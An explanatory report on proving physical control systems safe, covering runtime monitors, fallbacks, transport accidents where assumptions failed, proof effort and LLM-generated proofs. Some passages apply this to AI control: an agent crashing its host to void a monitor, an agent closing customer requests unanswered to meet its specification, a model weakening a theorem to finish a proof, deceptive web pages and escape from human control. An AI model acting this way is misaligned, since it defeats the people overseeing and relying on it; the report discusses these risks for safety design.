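In the earlier example, the car is 40.8 metres from the barrier at 20.2 m/s when it begins to brake, and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. The controller monitor passes because braking is the right decision. The plant monitor also passes because the car has only accelerated so far, and its acceleration matched the model. Neither monitor can measure how strong the brakes are until the car uses them.

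After 0.1 seconds of braking, the model allows a speed of at most 19.7 m/s, but the measured speed is 19.8 m/s, so the plant monitor raises the alarm. The car now has 38.8 metres left and needs 49.0 metres to stop at 4 m/s². If it has no other brake, the warning is too late, even though it came at the first opportunity.

Now suppose the car has a separate emergency brake that delivers 6 m/s². The outcome depends on when it engages:

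| Emergency brake engages | Outcome |
|---|---|
| After 0.1 seconds | The car stops 6.1 metres short |
| After 0.5 seconds | The car stops 3.6 metres short |
| After 1 second | The car stops 0.7 metres short |
| After 1.5 seconds | The car hits the barrier at 4.6 m/s |
| Never | The car hits the barrier at 9 m/s |

A fallback therefore has to work from the state the system is in when the monitor detects a violation. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about plant violations does not guarantee this. It shows that a fallback would preserve the invariant if it took over at the start of the violation, from the last state that passed the test, but the car has already left that state by the time the monitor can detect the violation.

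The fallback also must not rely on the assumption that has just failed. If the ordinary brakes are weak because they have overheated, a separate brake may well deliver 6 m/s². If they are weak because the road is wet, the emergency brake will probably be weak too, because it acts through the same tyres. In that case the engineers have to assume 4 m/s² from the start and keep the 53 metres that the proof then requires, or reduce the car's speed when it rains.

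### When the measurements are wrong

The monitor described so far relies on perfect measurements, but real sensors have errors, and some quantities have no sensor at all. The car's computer knows how much deceleration it requested but can only infer the actual deceleration from the change in speed. Mitsch and Platzer therefore have the monitor check whether the measurements could come from true values that the model allows, instead of requiring the measurements to fit the model exactly. If the model allows the brakes to be off by up to 0.3 m/s², for example, the monitor accepts any speed drop between 0.47 and 0.53 m/s in 0.1 seconds.

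Suppose the speedometer can be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s in either direction. The controller then has to allow for a true speed 0.1 m/s higher than the reading, which adds about 0.4 metres to the 42.8 metres it needs before accelerating. The error is harder to handle in the monitor, because the measured change in speed between two successive readings can be off by up to 0.2 m/s, while the weak brakes cause a shortfall of only 0.1 m/s per round. A monitor that only compares successive readings could therefore pass every round until the crash.

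The shortfall adds up over successive rounds, but the sensor error does not. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor carries forward a range of possible true values and narrows it with each new reading. In the car, the shortfall after five rounds is 0.5 m/s. Sensor error can hide at most 0.2 m/s of that. The remaining 0.3 m/s is more than the monitor has to tolerate, so it raises the alarm within half a second, early enough for the emergency brake.

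Mitsch and Platzer tested monitors in simulations with random disturbances. For a train controller with sensor error, the monitor passed no bad steps and raised false alarms on about 2% of the good ones. For a water tank, about 6% of the steps the monitor passed should have failed. Some monitors are also very large. With sensor error, the monitor for a robot that avoids obstacles contained 10,980 arithmetic and logical operations, after the attempt to simplify it ran out of time.

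The theorems assume that no sensor is wrong by more than its stated limit. This assumption matters most for constant errors. If the car's sensor always places the barrier 60 metres too far away, the measured distance still shrinks at the right rate. Every measurement then fits the model, and the monitor raises no alarm before the car hits the barrier. Detecting such an error requires a second source of information, such as another sensor or a map.

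### A monitor for Autoware

Ishii's 2026 study applies the method to the driving software Autoware, whose controller steers towards a series of waypoints, each with a target speed. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove two properties of his simplified vehicle model. First, the vehicle stays within a set distance of the arc that leads to its waypoint, and its speed is in the target range whenever it is close to the waypoint. Second, a vehicle moving forward with the waypoint ahead can always get there at the right speed.

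He then wrote the monitor by hand, following the ModelPlex approach. It reads recorded logs and checks whether each stretch of driving starts in a state the model permits and whether every steering and acceleration command stays within the model's limits. The logs came from 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, which Ishii ran in two simulators. One uses simple vehicle equations, and the other, AWSIM, has a more detailed physics engine. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the results were:

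| Stretch of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Started outside the model's conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Passed every check and reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Failed a check but reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Failed a check and missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Passed every check but missed the waypoint | 0% | 0% |

The last row was zero at every tolerance Ishii tried, but his proof doesn't guarantee this. He proved only that some sequence of commands reaches the waypoint, not that Autoware chooses it. The zeros are an experimental result, though they were consistent over thousands of stretches.

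The monitor also detected commands outside the model's limits. Autoware's controller should limit acceleration to 1 m/s², and Ishii set the model's limit at 1.5 m/s² to allow for occasional outliers, but the logs contained values up to 2.5 m/s². When he tightened the position tolerance to 5 centimetres, only 63.9% of stretches in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM passed every check and reached the waypoint. He concludes that Autoware follows its route to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s.

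These percentages exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no logs because planning or control failed. The study involved no real car and proved nothing about collisions. The monitor ran after the driving, so it could measure how well the model fit but could not intervene. Ishii considers it light enough to run during driving, and leaves its use for enforcing safety to future work.

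### What could an AI agent fall back on?

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for monitors that check the world model's assumptions and backup actions for when one fails. A train's backup action is to stop. Halting an AI agent works as a backup only if the world is safe when the agent does nothing.

Suppose an agent is moving a company's records from an old database to a new one. While the old database is intact, halting the agent is harmless, because people can discard the new copy and start again. Once the agent has deleted the old records, halting it no longer helps if the new ones are corrupt. In Simplex terms, the deletion takes the system out of the recoverable states. The check therefore has to come before the deletion, as it would with a controller monitor.

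Other agents have no safe moment to stop. A trading agent that halts halfway through a series of trades may leave its owner with large debts, so it needs a fallback more like the fighter aircraft's manoeuvre, such as a simple program that closes its positions in a fixed order. An email can't be recalled once an agent has sent it.

The system could be required to check a backup plan before every step, as Mehmood and colleagues do for aircraft, so that no one has to prove in advance that one fallback always works. But the check needs a model that predicts what the backup plan will do. If the agent's world model has just failed, a backup plan checked against the same model may fail too. For example, an emergency brake checked against a model that assumes a dry road may not stop a vehicle in time on a wet one.

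For world models built on fundamental physics, Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to require that the system never leaves the conditions in which the physical theories are known to be accurate. The verifier then has to rule out such a departure in advance, instead of leaving a monitor to detect it. A similar requirement for markets or people would depend on knowing where a model of them stops being accurate, and nobody has a formula for that as simple as the one for the car's stopping distance.

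*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that a Simplex system is safe only if its safety controller and decision module run in every control cycle, so a crash of the underlying operating system can void the guarantee. An AI agent with enough access to the computer it runs on could cause such a crash, accidentally or deliberately, which is a reason to run the monitor and the fallback on hardware the agent cannot reach.

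## What goes wrong in service that a proof does not cover?

A runtime monitor detects only the departures from the model that someone thought to measure. Accident investigators find many of the others. In each of six accidents and incidents in aviation and rail, a different kind of assumption failed. These cases show what a proof would have missed, but they can't be used to estimate how often verified systems fail, because no one had proved any of these systems safe as a whole.

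### Specification: when is an aircraft on the ground?

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. The brakes had come on late, partly because the software had not yet classified the aircraft as landed.

Jet airliners slow down on the runway with thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, wing panels that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. To prevent deployment in flight, the A320's software released the spoilers only if each main landing gear carried about 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the reversers only if both main landing gears carried that load.

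The pilots expected a crosswind and touched down on the right gear alone. The left gear followed nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Until then the load condition was false, and the speed condition was also false because the wheels were aquaplaning. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also named the braking design as a factor.

Airbus began using formal proof on flight software only years later. A proof of this logic would probably have succeeded, because the software did what its designers had specified. They wanted a rule that detected contact with the runway, but they wrote it in terms of loads and wheel speeds, which usually indicate contact. A second requirement, such as that the spoilers deploy within two seconds of the first wheel touching down, might have exposed the difference. A prover would then have found a counterexample, as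 long as the model included one-sided landings on a flooded runway.

### Sensing: a train that disappeared

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the collision to a faulty track circuit. A track circuit sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, so the system treats the track as empty when the signal reaches the receiver. In the faulty circuit, a spurious signal reached the receiver without passing through the rails, so the track appeared empty while a train was standing on it.

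Earlier trains had gone undetected at the same place, but they kept moving until the next circuit detected them. This one stopped entirely inside the section. The control system then commanded the train behind it to proceed at up to 55 mph.

Nobody had formally verified this equipment, and a proof about braking would not have helped. Platzer and Quesel's ETCS theorem assumes that the controller has the correct position of each train's rear, and here it did not. A plant monitor on the second train would also have detected no fault, because that train moved as a model would predict.

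### People: two instructions at once

On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later the collision avoidance system, TCAS, told the same crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, and all 71 people on board died.

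Researchers had written a formal specification of TCAS in the 1990s and checked parts of it by computer, but nobody had proved the whole system safe. Such a proof would have had to assume that pilots obey the system's instructions, as the ACAS X theorems do. If only one crew obeys, its manoeuvre can cause a collision.

The German investigators found that the international rules on this point were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization changed them in November 2003 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). Crews must now follow the system's instruction even if a controller contradicts it. This fixed the faulty assumption by changing people's behaviour and left the software's basic logic the same.

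### Operating domain: the alert that stops near the ground

On 29 January 2025 a regional jet flying for American Airlines and a US Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet carried TCAS, which operated as designed, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

A TCAS traffic advisory warns pilots that another aircraft is near, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. The NTSB's (2026) board meeting slides put the traffic advisory at about 20 seconds before the collision. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS does not issue them below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, or below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. According to another NTSB (2026) presentation, pilots may not manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone.

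The limit exists because a sudden descent near the ground can be as dangerous as the other aircraft. But it also switches off the strongest alert in the crowded airspace around airports. The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the newer system for airliners, which no airline had yet put into service. The unmodified system would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier. With a lower altitude limit, it would also have given the crew manoeuvring instructions, reducing the risk of a collision by more than 90%. A standards team is now studying such changes, and NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* collected pilots' opinions on them.

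Nobody had proved TCAS safe at any altitude. The ACAS X theorem would not have applied even if ACAS X had been on board, because it requires every advisory to pass a safety test and guarantees nothing while a rule suppresses advisories.

The NTSB treated the limits of the alerting systems as a contributing factor. Its probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and includes the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to keep apart by sight. The helicopter crew twice reported seeing the jet. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that poor reception kept the crew from hearing the word "circling", which would have told them that the jet was heading for a different runway. Then a 0.8-second press of a microphone switch in the helicopter blocked the words "pass behind that". The controller,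 who was handling 12 aircraft, expected the crew to keep clear because pilots usually did. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, also cites a study in which expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to notice abnormal events.

### Configuration data: speed limits that a restart erased

The Cambrian lines in Wales use ETCS, the train control system that Platzer and Quesel modelled. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran there without the temporary speed limits that should have applied. One passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, but the limits were there to give people at level crossings enough warning. Someone who can see 200 metres of track has 24 seconds to cross before a train travelling at 30 km/h arrives, and 9 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

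*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2019) describes a signalling fault on a British railway. The radio block controller kept temporary speed limits in memory that was erased whenever it restarted. It restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen, and a second computer then had to send the limits again. The night before the incident, the second computer failed to do so, probably because a corrupt database entry had stopped the part of its program that handled the transfer. Nobody could confirm this because the staff who restored the service deleted the database and overwrote the logs.

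The designers knew that the second computer was not reliable enough for speed supervision, which needed safety integrity level 4, the highest. The computer met only level 2, so they required a signaller to compare the limits on a screen with a printed list before trains could run again. But the part of the program that had stopped also supplied the screen. It still showed the limits from before the restart, all marked with green flags, and the button to resume service became active. The signallers could not see the problem from the information in front of them.

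RAIB found no written requirement that the transfer and the display use separate data paths. The two parts of the program that handled communication had watchdogs, which raise an alarm if a link fails, but the part between them had none. Before new signalling went into service on a French high-speed line, the supplier moved the limits into permanent memory, so a restart could not erase them. It did not make the same change in Wales because it trusted the signallers' check.

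RAIB describes a development process with prescribed reviews and tests, and reports no mathematical proof of the software. The ETCS braking theorem, which shows that a train obeys its movement authority, would still have held throughout the morning. These trains did obey their authorities, but the authorities lacked the speed limits.

At first, staff re-entered the limits by hand after every restart and sent out a test train. RAIB also recommended a technical fix, and Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator in *RAIB Report*, said the regulator had closed that recommendation.

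### Interaction: old and new signalling on one line

On 15 November 2017, a train in Singapore stopped about ten metres behind another at Joo Koon station, then moved forward and hit it, injuring 38 people. The line was changing from an older signalling system to one in which trains report their positions by radio, and the two had to work together during the change. According to the Land Transport Authority, the front train had lost a protective software feature when it passed over a faulty signalling circuit earlier in its journey.

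The authority reported no formal proof covering the two systems together. Separate proofs would not have been enough, since each would have made assumptions about equipment that the other system supplied. Rail staff responded by separating the systems, running no trains between Joo Koon and the next station until the older line had switched to the new signalling in 2018.

### Bugs in software that had been verified

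In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each runs on several computers that must stay consistent with one another. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

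The interface is a weak point because the code there has to make the verified program's assumptions true. For example, a proof may assume that every message arrives either complete or not at all. Someone has to write code that ensures this on a real network, and the proof does not cover that code. Similarly, the proofs for the pump whose reservoir seemed to refill itself did not cover the range of the stored number.

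These were research prototypes, so the bug count is weak evidence about industrial software such as Line 14's. Testing the boundaries between verified and unverified code also helped. A tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### What proofs assume and what broke

The survey by Li and colleagues shows which assumptions researchers tend to write down. An assumption could have several labels, and the shares below are of all 637. The nearest label for each accident is a matter of judgement, but the comparison is still useful:

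| What broke | Case | Nearest label in the survey | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Warsaw | None, because the survey labels assumptions | Not applicable |
| Sensing | Fort Totten | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |
| People | Überlingen | Human behaviour | Under 6% |
| Operating domain | Washington | Model validity | 14.3% |
| Configuration data | Cambrian lines | Fixed tools and prior data, such as simulators and risk maps | 10.0% |
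| Interaction | Joo Koon | Environment and other agents | 7.1% |

More than half of the labels concern modelling. Most of those are for the mathematical form of the model, a label that makes up 35.5% of the total and fits none of the six accidents. The papers therefore describe their simplifications of the system at length, but say much less about what happens when a sensor loses an object or a person does something unexpected. Safety guarantees also relied on perception assumptions less often than guarantees of performance or feasibility did, although missed obstacles are an obvious danger.

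The survey understates some of these concerns. It left out research on human-machine interaction, and Li and colleagues warn that they may have counted assumptions about sensors under their broad label for abstraction. The accidents aren't a representative sample either, since each illustrates a different kind of gap. The mismatch between the survey and the accidents is a reason to check the neglected assumptions, but it doesn't show that they fail more often.

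### Which gaps would an AI system share?

An AI agent that works through software would face all six. Suppose a company's agent answers customer requests, and its specification requires that no request stay open for more than a day. The agent can satisfy the specification by closing requests without answering them. This is the Warsaw problem, in which a measurable condition stands in for the one people care about.

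The agent also relies on the files, web pages and database records it reads, much as a physical system relies on sensors. A record that wrongly shows an account as empty would mislead the agent, as the track circuit misled the Metro. Web pages pose a further danger because someone can write one to deceive the agent.

Many plans for AI safety include a person who approves important actions. The Cambrian signallers had that role, but their approval was worthless because their screen depended on the part that had failed. A person who approves an agent's action after reading the agent's own summary of it has the same problem. An independent check needs a separate source of information, such as the database's log of what the agent changed. Approval can also become routine, as it did for the Washington controller.

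Lists of permitted and forbidden actions are configuration data, and an agent that restarts without them may do something they forbade without breaking any rule it still has. Interactions between systems are harder to deal with than missing configuration, because an agent on the internet encounters software its developers have never heard of, whereas Singapore had only two signalling systems to separate.

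The operating domain is probably the worst of these gaps. TCAS's limit is an altitude in feet, which an onboard instrument measures. Nobody has a comparable number for the situations in which a general AI system's world model holds. Accidents also tend to expose these gaps by chance, whereas a capable planner may steer towards them as it searches for high-scoring plans.

### Failures that can happen only once

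Aviation and rail became safer partly by learning from accidents. If a design flaw causes one crash per million flights, a fleet making 10,000 flights a day will have its first such crash after about 100 days on average. That crash is a disaster, but engineers can then correct the flaw in every aircraft and prevent later ones.

Warnings often precede the first disaster, but they help only if people record them and act on them. Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The Washington Metro had near-collisions at Rosslyn in 2005 after a track circuit failed to detect trains. Its engineers developed a better test, but the NTSB found that the Metro had not adopted it systemwide. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns about the helicopter route before the 2025 collision.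 The same pump faults kept recurring until the FDA changed its approach.

An AI system used by thousands of companies would also produce small failures to learn from, but its copies share the same flaws and may receive the same input on the same day. A misleading web page could affect every copy that reads it before anyone has a correction ready, whereas a wet runway and a one-sided landing affect one aircraft at a time.

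The other difficulty is a failure after which nobody can correct the system, such as its permanent escape from human control. Engineers have no accident record from which to estimate the probability of such a failure, and they could not use the first case to prevent a second. They would have to find the false assumption in advance. Minor incidents could help them, as the ones at Rosslyn could have helped the Metro, but only if the minor failures have the same cause as the major one.

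## How much work does a proof take, and what has AI changed?

Searching for false assumptions is only part of the work behind a proof about a physical system. Someone also has to build the model, state the property, find the invariants, settle the arithmetic and connect the model to the code, then repeat much of this when the design changes. Software can check some of this work:

| Part of the work | What a machine can check | What needs judgement |
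|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Its syntax, and whether it has any runs at all | Whether its equations fit the real system |
| Stating the property | Whether the model satisfies it | Whether it covers the hazard |
| Finding invariants | Whether a proposed invariant works | Finding one, when automatic search fails |
| Settling the arithmetic | All of it, in principle | How to simplify it when the solver takes too long |
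| Linking the model to the code | Whether the code stays within the modelled controller's choices | Whether sensors and brakes behave as the model assumes |
| Repeating the work after a change | Which old proofs still succeed | Whether the model and the property are still the right ones |

Invariants are hard to find but easy to check. If someone proposes a bad invariant for the car, the proof fails, so it doesn't matter whether an expert derived it or someone guessed it. This makes finding invariants a good task for language models, which produce many plausible answers and some wrong ones.

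### Measured effort

Papers on KeYmaera X rarely report how many hours people spent on a proof. They usually count proof steps, lines of script or seconds of computing. For example, the 2020 competition report by Mitsch and colleagues gives 327 lines for the model, property and proof of a lunar lander, and 1,141 lines for a rollercoaster with ten parts. Line counts don't measure how long the work took, because a one-line invariant can take days to find.

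Human-written scripts still helped considerably on the competition's ten large case studies, mainly because a person can tell which facts matter for a subgoal and discard the rest, leaving the arithmetic solver a smaller problem.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the few figures in working time, an anecdote about an expert who took three days to prove a model of a nuclear plant's coolant system by hand. The controller in that model has to absorb enough heat by a deadline without discharging too much coolant.

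The best-documented case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which involves no physics. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its 8,700 lines of C needed about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 per line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and eleven into seL4 itself. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, a fifth of the time spent on the proof work specific to seL4.

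The effort bought a strong result. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, notes that seL4 held up when security testers attacked real systems that used it, including a helicopter. She adds that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. (On Line 14, a prover handled 92% of the obligations automatically, but that still left people with about 2,200.)

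### What one change does to a proof

Suppose the engineers who proved the car safe learn that its brakes engage 0.3 seconds after the computer requests them, and that the car keeps its speed in the meantime. They have to add this delay, τ (the Greek letter tau), to the model, along with a clock s that measures the time since the request. Most of the proof changes:

- **Permitted starts:** The car now needs vτ + v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, that is 46 metres instead of 40.
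- **The test χ:** The car may be travelling at v + Aε when it requests the brakes, so the test gains the term (v + Aε)τ. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate only if the barrier is at least 48.9 metres away, up from 42.8.
- **The invariant:** While the car waits for its brakes, the condition becomes v² ≤ 2b(m − x − v(τ − s)).
- **The cases:** The proof needs a new case for the wait, and it has to cover rounds in which the car starts out waiting and ends up braking.

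The new case is easy because the distance to the barrier and the distance the car will cover before the brakes engage shrink at the same rate. The calculation for the braking car does not change.

The new clock also creates new ways to get the model wrong. The controller repeats its brake request every 0.1 seconds. If the model restarts the clock with each repeat, the modelled brakes never engage and the proof fails, which reveals the mistake. But if the clock starts at 0.3 and the modeller forgets to reset it for a new request, the modelled brakes always engage immediately, and the old test passes the proof even though the real car needs six more metres.

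Klein and colleagues measured how much work it took to change seL4. One new system call, which combined a few existing ones, took a day to design and build and less than a person-week to prove. Adding interrupts and memory management, which affect much of the kernel, took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to prove.

Users of KeYmaera X can limit how much of a proof they must redo after a change by proving parts of the system separately as lemmas. In an example from Mitsch, a controller doubles a number whenever it isn't negative, and the number then decays towards zero. The claim to prove is that the number never becomes negative. One lemma covers the decay, and a second uses the first to cover a full round of doubling and decay. If the controller tripled the number instead, the decay lemma would still hold, but the proof script for the round would need editing because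 it includes the doubling instruction.

A proof can also break when the model stays the same. In 2020, a new version of KeYmaera X was faster and proved more examples automatically, but it failed on a few nonlinear ones that the previous version had proved with human help.

### Proofs and invariants from language models

Few studies have tested language models on hybrid systems, which mix decisions with continuous motion. In two related papers, *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) and *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), language models write certificates, formulas that prove a system safe or stable, but mostly for simpler systems without that mix. In Kabra and Laurent's 2026 paper, they write complete KeYmaera X proofs. In an earlier paper by the same group, *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), they write the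 formal models of the systems.

| Study | Task set | Solved | What checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taheri and colleagues, 2025 | Barrier certificates for 100 systems, 68 of which also need a controller | 90 with Claude Sonnet 4, 46 with GPT-4o | Solvers such as Z3 |
| Cao and colleagues, 2026 | Safety and stability certificates for 105 systems | 81 | Solvers for 85% of the conditions in those 81, Lean's kernel for the rest |
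| Kabra and colleagues, 2026 | Proofs for 5 hybrid case studies | 5 with GPT-5 | KeYmaera X's kernel, with a solver for the arithmetic |
| Kabra and colleagues, 2025 | Models of 20 physics problems | 14 with o3 | Comparison with the known answer |

AI companies have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the rates probably understate what is possible now.

In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, two variables start within 0.6 of the origin and must stay more than 1 away from the point (2, 2). A language model proposed a steering rule and suggested the circle of radius 1 around the origin as a boundary that no path crosses outwards. Solvers confirmed that the steering stays within its limits and that the circle separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. The last condition, that every path on the circle heads inwards, contains a cosine, and the solver ran out of time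 on it. A language model then wrote a Lean proof. The first two attempts failed because of a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument, but the third passed.

Cao and colleagues let the model write only the proof. The software fixes the statement in advance and rejects proofs with gaps or extra axioms. Otherwise, the model could weaken the statement to finish the proof.

The model repaired far more failed proofs when it got detailed feedback. Of 26 conditions whose first Lean proof had failed, it repaired the proof for one when told only that the attempt had failed, for 17 when given Lean's raw error messages, and for 21 when those messages were sorted by type and location.

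The study also found a weakness in older certificate tools, which often allow a small numerical tolerance or ignore a region around the origin. Five of them produced certificates for 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 passed when the researchers required the exact conditions. To speed up the numerical search, Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, trained a language model to propose certificates, which leaves the numerical software with an easier check. They report that this is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical methods.

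In the 2026 study of KeYmaera X, GPT-5 proposes a proof script, the prover runs it, and GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong before trying again. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of the five cases. GPT-5 solved two when given the full history of its failed attempts, and all five when given summaries instead. The coolant system had taken an expert three days, but the first group of four parallel runs found a proof in 47 minutes for about $7. Another case, a train with air brakes and rolling resistance, took 44 minutes and also cost about $7. A similar proof for a freight train had taken people a lot of work.

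The researchers chose the five cases themselves and counted a case as solved if one of eight runs succeeded. Allowing repeated attempts matters less here than in most AI tests, because failed runs cost money but do not produce false theorems. However, the kernel relies on Z3 for the arithmetic, as it does in many human-written proofs.

Language models also write proofs about ordinary programs. AutoVerus, which Chenyuan Yang and colleagues published in 2025, wrote correct proofs for more than 90% of 150 small tasks in the programming language Rust. Verus, the tool that checked them, relies on the solver Z3 and has no small kernel like Lean's.

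### Models from language models

In the 2025 kinematics study, language models had to turn physics word problems into formal models in differential game logic, which extends dL to two players. One problem is to find the average speed of a point that covers half of a distance at speed v₀, then spends half of the remaining time at v₁ and the other half at v₂.

The paper shows a flawed model of this problem. It has the right three phases and the right conditions for switching between them, but it lets the player run every phase for zero seconds. The point then covers no distance in no time, so any average speed counts as correct, and a prover would accept the claim that it is a million metres per second. Replacing one assignment with a test fixes the model.

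The researchers could catch this automatically because they had the textbook answer. Their software worked out which average speeds the model allows and compared them with that answer. The comparison also showed that the textbook's formula holds only if the distance isn't zero and certain speeds are positive, conditions the textbook leaves out.

The 70% success rate counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed. An engineer with a new system has no textbook answer to show which attempt is correct. The six problems that no language model solved may not all be failures, though, because the best models for them were too complex for the checking software.

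### Does cheap proof remove the main cost?

Most of the work in building verified software like seL4 is proof. The kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write and eleven to prove, so eliminating the proof effort would cut the total by more than 80%. Someone would still have to read the specification, which is about 4,900 lines long. That is far shorter than the 200,000-line proof but more than half as long as the C code.

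For a physical system, building the model may take a larger share of the effort, though nobody seems to have measured this. The work on freight-train controllers started from equations the regulator had already written. A team without such equations has to decide which forces matter and measure the constants, and a language model cannot take physical measurements, such as those of a train's brakes.

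The predator-prey case in the 2026 study shows what a reviewer would have to notice. A forest department has to keep predator and prey numbers above set minimums, and it can add animals at unpredictable intervals. GPT-5 proved that the department can always succeed by adding exactly enough animals to reach the point where births and deaths balance, after which the numbers stay constant indefinitely.

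The proof is correct, but it assumes that the department knows the exact number of animals and their exact birth and death rates. In these equations, populations that miss the balance point by a few animals cycle above and below it. If the balance point is only just above the minimum, the cycle takes them below the minimum. The theorem also assumes that neither population starts above the balance point, because the department cannot remove animals. It therefore doesn't cover a forest with too many deer, and the prover does not check whether that exclusion is acceptable.

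In the same study, GPT-5 also designed controllers from an informal description. In a variant without the initial planning step, one of the three controllers that passed verification did not match the user's description. Verification could establish that the controller was safe in the model, but not that it was what the user had asked for.

Ammann expects that, as AI produces more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit. Her programme now funds tools for this audit as well as for the proofs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* lists five checks for a generated specification: that its syntax is correct, its types are consistent, something can satisfy it, it traces back to the system's requirements, and it agrees with observed behaviour. The flawed model of the moving point would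 pass the first three, which are the easiest to automate.

Reviewers can also ask the prover to prove something that should be false, such as that the car has an absurd average speed or that it stops safely from one metre away at 20 m/s. If the proof succeeds, something is wrong with the model. Reviewers can compare the model's predictions with measurements from test runs, as the kinematics paper suggests, though this checks the model only under the test conditions.

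None of these studies measured how long a person needs to review an AI-written model, so it is unclear how much of the saved effort the review would use up. Reading a model may be quicker than writing one, but it is easier to miss something when reading. Engineers who write their own model learn from failed proofs which conditions they forgot. If an AI system adds the missing condition and tries again, the engineers learn about it only if they notice it in the final list of assumptions.

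## Why has industry adopted hybrid-systems verification so little?

The work of proof is one obstacle to adoption, and if it were the main one, language models could soon lead companies to reconsider. But surveys of people who verify systems have identified other obstacles, some of which would remain even if proofs took no work.

### Where proof is routine

Chip makers use formal verification routinely, partly because they cannot patch a flaw in silicon they have already sold. In 1994 Intel took a charge of $475 million after its Pentium processor turned out to make errors in division. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) asked 30 questions of 130 specialists, three of whom commented that hardware companies have virtually no gap between research and practice.

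Proof is also established in rail signalling, some avionics software and some cloud computing. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon Web Services proves properties that hold for all users and all configurations. ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, checks models of its machines' behaviour and generates code from those models.

These proofs are about circuits, programs and settings. As far as published accounts show, none of the hybrid-systems proofs about trains and aircraft described earlier was part of the evidence for certifying a product. DAIDALUS comes closest. A US standard includes it, but its proofs involve no differential equations for the controls.

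*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) gives the most direct survey evidence. Between 2017 and 2019, 216 people answered its questionnaire, which was advertised in online groups and mailing lists for engineers of critical systems. Respondents had used formal methods least for dynamical systems, which change continuously over time. They planned to use formal methods more in every listed industry, but more of them planned to reduce than to increase their use for describing dynamical systems.

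The sample leans towards people who already know formal methods, so use among engineers in general is probably even lower. But most respondents are software and systems engineers, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler note that control engineers might have answered differently.

### What the specialists blame

Garavel and his co-authors asked what limits the adoption of formal methods in industry. Each expert could choose up to 12 answers, including these:

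| Limiting factor | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit into the industrial design process | 66.9% |
| The methods don't fit into standard certification | 46.9% |
| The methods address only a small part of all problems | 36.9% |
| The methods cost too much for no immediate benefit | 26.9% |
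| Other approaches to software quality work better | 13.1% |

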